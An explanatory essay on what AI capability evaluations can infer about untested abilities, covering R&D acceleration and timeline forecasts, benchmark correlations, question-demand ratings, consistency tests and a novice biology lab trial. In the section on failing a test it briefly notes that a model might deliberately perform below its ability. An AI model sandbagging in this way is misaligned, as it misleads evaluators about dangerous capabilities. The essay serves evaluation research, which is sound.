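If AI really makes researchers 10 times as productive, and one kind of work cannot replace another, then tasks that AI doesn't speed up can take at most a tenth of the old working time. That is hard to reconcile with the limits METR found, unless strong skills are making up for weak ones. It is also far more than the speed-up of about 1.6 times that *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in the spring for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because engineering is only part of research, but a rise from 1.6 to 10 within a year would suggest either the kind of jump shown in the table above or an error in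 one of the estimates.

### Compute as the limit

Alternatively, researchers may be less productive than Cotra thinks but have more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that once AI makes ideas quick to code, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

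He uses a model in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour 10 times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, progress goes about 3.5 times as fast. If compute also rises tenfold, progress goes 10 times as fast, and AI gets 55% of the credit. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

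Tadepalli admits that he assumes extra compute always costs the same. If the cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, the company would buy much less, and AI's share would go back up to 80%. It is also debatable whether compute should get separate credit if the company bought it only because AI made it useful. The distinction between AI and compute matters more for the future, because copying a model takes moments while building a data centre takes much longer.

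How much this limits the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which researchers do not know. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it with two models. In the first, compute and labour substitute for each other easily, so AI researchers could speed up progress without much more computing power. The second accounts for the growing cost of experiments on AI models as large as today's best, and gives an elasticity of about zero. The data on companies' compute and wages were too limited to settle which is right.

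If the second model is right, even an AI system with no weak skills would have to wait for its experiments. Uneven abilities would then be only one of two limits on the loop, and fixing the last weak skill would speed up research less than in the ten-task example.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance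 that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They estimate from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

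| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
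| Keep only those runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. If the company's progress looks faster than it is, several of the dates will be too early.

The group's view has also changed a lot in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, the group put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that changed so much after one report could change again. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI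 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration was already visible and that the forecasters should have expected it.

The earliest date, February 2027, depends heavily on AI's research taste. In a typical run of the group's model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model estimates taste from the speed of progress, without testing it directly. If extra compute for experiments caused much of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, the model overestimates AI's taste, and February 2027 is too early.

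## What can a capability test say about abilities it did not test?

The AI Futures Project used the speed of Anthropic's progress to estimate AI's skill at choosing experiments, without testing that skill. Most evaluations depend on a similar inference. Evaluators run a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, and developers, customers and governments then draw conclusions about tasks that nobody ran. For example, a hospital that hears a model passed a medical exam wants to know how well the model would handle its patients.

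How well a test score predicts untested abilities depends on how abilities relate to one another. If one general ability lies behind every score, almost any varied set of tasks will measure it, and the choice between vocabulary, number puzzles and chess problems matters little. Spearman called this the "indifference of the indicator". If abilities are separate, a score covers only the ability tested, so each ability needs its own test, and evaluators will miss any ability that nobody has thought of.

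### How much one score narrows the range

Current models seem to lie between these extremes. Epoch AI's median rank correlation is 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. These figures can show how much a coding score tells us about a model's mathematics:

1. Square the correlation. For 0.68 this gives 0.46, the share of the variance in mathematics scores that coding scores account for.
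2. Subtract the result from 1, which leaves 0.54.
3. Take the square root to turn the remaining variance into a standard deviation. The result is 0.73.

Among models with the same coding score, mathematics scores still vary 73% as much as they do among all models. When two tests are in the same category, models with the same score on one vary 61% as much on the other. Both figures are approximate because they treat rank correlations as ordinary correlations.

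Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is unusually good at mathematics, meaning more than one standard deviation above the average model. If scores follow a bell curve, the chances are as follows.

| What the evaluator knows | Chance that the model is unusually good at mathematics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| It is one standard deviation below average at coding | 1% |
| It is average at coding | 9% |
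| It is one standard deviation above average at coding | 33% |

A very low coding score is reassuring, but an average one still leaves more than half of the original chance.

Adding tests from other categories can only partly predict performance in an untested one. If every pair of categories correlates at 0.68, ten tests from ten categories leave 59% of the spread in an eleventh unexplained, and even an unlimited number would leave 57%. That 57% is specific to the untested category, so only a test in that category can measure it.

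The uncertainty is probably larger when evaluators compare new models with one another, because Epoch AI's data include models released years apart, and progress over time raises the correlations. If the coding scores of this year's models vary half as much as those in the full data, the correlation falls from 0.68 to about 0.42. Mathematics scores would then vary 91% as much among models with the same coding score as among all of this year's models.

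### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

These calculations assume that a mathematics test has construct validity, meaning that it measures mathematical ability. Kearns traces the term to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. He points out that users want to know whether a model can file their taxes or teach their children, not how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark.

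A score can be misleading because the model may have seen the questions during training or the answer key may contain mistakes. Some models' scores also change a lot when researchers change only the names in an arithmetic problem. Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect tests will cancel out their flaws, which works if the flaws are unrelated. But if every mathematics test consists of short questions with a single right answer, averaging a hundred of them will not show whether a model can work out which calculation a messy situation needs.

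Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard that combines six benchmarks, including graduate-level science, competition mathematics and following instructions. They compared six ways in which abilities could produce the answers, and preferred the one with a general factor behind every question and a further factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored steadily higher on the general factor.

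Grouping the questions by benchmark explained only part of what remained. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, so that a "mathematics" group could contain science questions, the more flexible statistical models still fitted the data well. Some pairs of questions were also more closely correlated than any of the proposed abilities could explain, perhaps because they shared features unrelated to the intended ability, such as their format.

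Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for factors such as model size and who had submitted the model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed there. Some of what this method treats as noise may be real differences in ability, since a skilled team can train a better model than others of the same size. Even so, the result is a concern for safety evaluators, who care most about the strongest models.

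The study also suggests that some kinds of training improve one ability while weakening another. Training models to follow instructions raised the factor for instruction-following but lowered the one for reasoning about long stories. As with Krakauer's negative correlations, part of this pattern could be a by-product of removing the general factor first.

Kearns used data from the same leaderboard, so the two studies are not independent evidence for a general factor. He developed a statistical model that treats model size as an influence on ability rather than as an ability itself. It predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than an earlier method based on principal components.

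### Rating the questions instead of the models

A method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from what each question requires. Prunty and colleagues used a similar approach in their comparison of AI systems. Microsoft's *ADeLe* and an essay by the ADeLe Team describe how it works:

1. Experts write a scale from 0 to 5 for each of 18 demands, such as attention, reasoning, knowledge of a particular science, and the time the task would take a person.
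2. The researchers use these scales to rate every question in a collection of public benchmarks.
3. They run a model on the questions and find, for each demand, the level at which it succeeds half of the time. That level is the model's ability score.
4. They predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly by comparing the question's demands with the model's abilities.

For example, suppose a chemistry question requires level 2 knowledge of chemistry and level 4 reasoning. A model at level 4 in chemistry knowledge and level 3 in reasoning will probably get it wrong. We would have expected it to get the question right based on its score on a chemistry test that mostly rewards memory.

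The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team listed the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks was supposed to measure and compared them with a list of those its questions required. The best match was 40%, for a set of university science problems, and nine of the 14 scored 0%. Each percentage appears to be the number of abilities on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A benchmark that scored 0% can still be useful, but its name is a poor guide to what a model's high score on it means.

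Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. This helps explain some contradictory claims about AI, since people who cite different scores will disagree about whether the model can reason, even though its ability is the same.

The team measured its predictions with a statistic called AUROC. This is the probability that the method gave a better chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

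| | New questions from familiar kinds of task | Questions from kinds of task left out of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The team's scores for entirely unfamiliar kinds of task are slightly lower, but they are AUROC scores, which are not directly comparable with accuracy.

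The small drop between the two columns matters because it means the ratings capture something that carries over from one kind of task to another. But the unfamiliar tasks were still written benchmark questions, so the result does not show that the method can predict success on a week-long project or in a laboratory. The 15 models are also much weaker than today's, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that it needs new versions of the method for more powerful models and agents.

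The team prefers ratings of each question's demands to factor analysis, partly because factor analysis misses any ability that all models have or all models lack. A question's demands also stay the same whoever attempts it, whereas a scale such as Epoch's index shifts as new models and benchmarks are added.

However, a list of abilities chosen in advance may leave something out. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check the predictions against real results. That is reasonable for abilities that many benchmark questions require. But a benchmark might have no questions that require a rare and dangerous skill, and then checking the predictions would not reveal that the list had left it out.

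### The floor and the ceiling

Such predictions describe how often a model will succeed, but people may care more about whether it can ever succeed, or whether it always will. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, call these the ceiling and the floor of a model's ability, and argue that most benchmarks hide the floor. Their test contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details, and each of the 18 models answered every question six times.

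| Measure | Average of the five best models | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 97% | 93% |
| Correct at least once in 16 tries, four at each question in a group | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on all 16 tries | 86% | 74% |

If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

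The groups of similar questions also test the simplest inference, from one task to an almost identical one. Failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any mistake had mistakes on only one question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same question, while all 18 made few mistakes on the other three.

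Small details in a question can affect how models from several companies answer it, even when most people would hardly notice the difference. A model that answers one version of a question correctly may get another wrong, and a wrong answer does not show that it lacks the skill.

Visual errors, most often misjudged positions or directions in an image or miscounted objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

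Developers may miss such weaknesses because they have stopped testing for them. Mineault and colleagues found that several of GPT-4's launch tests in 2023 measured only basic abilities, such as understanding language. Almost none of the tests that companies published with their leading models in late 2025 did so, apparently because developers assumed that models had mastered these abilities.

The test does not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so models would make fewer mistakes on everyday questions. Four people tried the first question in each group with only pen and paper. They were right 91% of the time on the questions that made the final test, less often than the best models. Nobody measured people's consistency, but a person who was right 91% of the time, with independent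 mistakes, would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five.

People and the models differed more clearly in which kinds of question they got wrong. Across 19 kinds, the two groups' accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. A manager who guesses a model's weak points from experience with human staff will therefore often check the wrong things.

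Whether the floor or the ceiling matters more depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants AI to pay its invoices needs a high floor, because one mistake may be expensive. Someone who wants to prevent misuse needs to know the ceiling, because a criminal can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a harmful task one time in ten and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will produce at least one success 88% of the time. The criminal must also be able to tell which attempt worked, and that is easy with a stolen password but much harder with an experiment.

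### What a strange mistake shows

*Humanity's First Exam* is a mild form of adversarial testing, in which testers search for cases that make a system fail. Critics of AI have long used such cases as evidence that a system does not really understand anything. For example, changes to a picture that no person would notice can make an image-recognition program label it as something completely different.

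Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this conclusion depends on a hidden assumption that intelligence is a single scale. On a single scale, a mistake that no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would place the system far below people. If intelligence has a great many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats their susceptibility to optical illusions as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

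Some researchers call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI has a different structure and history and should be expected to fail in different places. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, and their wings work differently and suit different conditions. Similarly, a program that recognises objects by its own method will succeed in most of the same cases as a person but fail in others. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 support this for image recognition. Programs that seemed to be fooled were responding consistently to patterns that people cannot see but that are really in the pictures.

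The argument applies equally to impressive results, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can judge a system's general intelligence from a few tasks.

They are right that a single failure is weak evidence, and this would be true even if ability were a single scale, because intelligent people also make absurd mistakes. But their advice never to generalise from a test of one capacity goes too far. An evaluator who ignored a correlation of 0.68 would make worse predictions. However, that correlation describes differences between AI models on ordinary benchmarks, not how AI compares with people or how models perform on tasks unlike any benchmark.

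On this view, adversarial testing is still useful for finding where a system fails, which people who plan to rely on the system need to know, but it can't measure how intelligent the system is.

### Passing a knowledge test

Evaluators particularly worry that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They can't test this directly, so they test knowledge that seems related. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. This looked like evidence that o3 would give a beginner expert help.

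Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the inference in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had to complete tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, without instructions or human help. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous topics switched off. The others had only the internet.

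| | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group had slightly higher success rates in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

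The knowledge test probably overstated how much the models help beginners, because experts wrote its questions in technical language and beginners do not ask questions that way. Beginners may also fail to notice wrong answers, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading. The danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help, which a test of the model's knowledge does not measure.

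This trial does not prove that AI is safe in biology. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and biology-specific systems released since then make fewer errors with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also tested only beginners. Someone with laboratory training could spot many of the mistakes that misled them, and might gain more from the same model.

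### Failing a test

A rule-out test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, usually because it fails at something easier or at a necessary part of the task. This reasoning assumes that the dangerous task requires the tested skill, which is often less certain than it looks because a model may do the harder task in a different way. Bhatia's small model solved scrambled sliding puzzles almost perfectly but failed on puzzles one move from the solution. Anyone who had tested it only on the easy puzzles would have concluded that it could not solve the hard ones.

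Failure also depends on the test setup. The same model can score much higher with more time to reason or better tools, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability. Evaluators can't rely on the model's own account of its abilities either. Mineault and colleagues cite evidence that current models consistently overestimate what they can do.

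A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to do it. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a harmful task. If its true success rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30), so evaluators can be fairly confident that the rate is below 10%. They can't exclude a rate of 5%, which would produce 30 failures in a row about 21% of the time. At that rate, a criminal who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. These figures apply only to that task in that setup, so evaluators need further evidence to draw conclusions about other versions of it.

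### Testing without knowing which view is right

Evaluators usually can't wait for researchers to settle whether AI has one general ability. Each kind of test result means something different under the modular and general views, but evaluators can choose a response that makes sense under both.

| Result | If one ability drives most scores | If abilities are largely separate | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
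| Low scores on a broad set of tests | Dangerous skills are probably weak | A dangerous skill may still be strong if training happened to develop it | Test the dangerous skill directly, starting with those closest to the model's known strengths |
| High scores on a broad set of tests | Dangerous skills are probably strong | Untested skills could be strong or weak | Assume they are strong until a direct test shows otherwise |
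| High scores on a knowledge test | Practical skill has probably improved too | Practical skill may lag far behind | Run a practical test |
| Failure at one necessary step | The next general improvement may remove it | It may last until someone works on it | Rely on it only for this model, and test the next one again |

The responses lean towards caution because an unnecessary test wastes time and money, while a false assurance about a biological weapon could lead to many deaths. A mistake about an ordinary product would usually do less harm, so a company might reasonably trust a high general score and correct the occasional error.

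A model's failure at a necessary step is the most useful evidence for ruling out danger, because the argument holds whether intelligence is modular or general. If a project needs five steps and nobody can complete the fourth, the project fails however good the model is at the others. But the evaluator must also show that the user could not do that step alone, hire someone who can, or use a different tool. In the laboratory trial, the AI models struggled to choose DNA sequences, which a trained biologist could have done without them. Such gaps can also close quickly, as most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 did within eight months.

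Evaluators can also measure how well their own inferences work. Before running a new test, they can write down a prediction based on existing scores, then compare it with the result. If their predictions are usually close even for unfamiliar tasks, evaluators have some reason to trust similar predictions where a direct test is impossible. If the predictions are often far off, they need a wider margin of safety. For dangerous abilities, the largest errors matter more than the average error, especially when a model did much better than expected.

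The laboratory trial was one such check. A companion study had asked biology experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict its results. They expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The first prediction was nearly twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate. The researchers had planned the trial's size around even higher rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence about the smaller effect that AI may have had.
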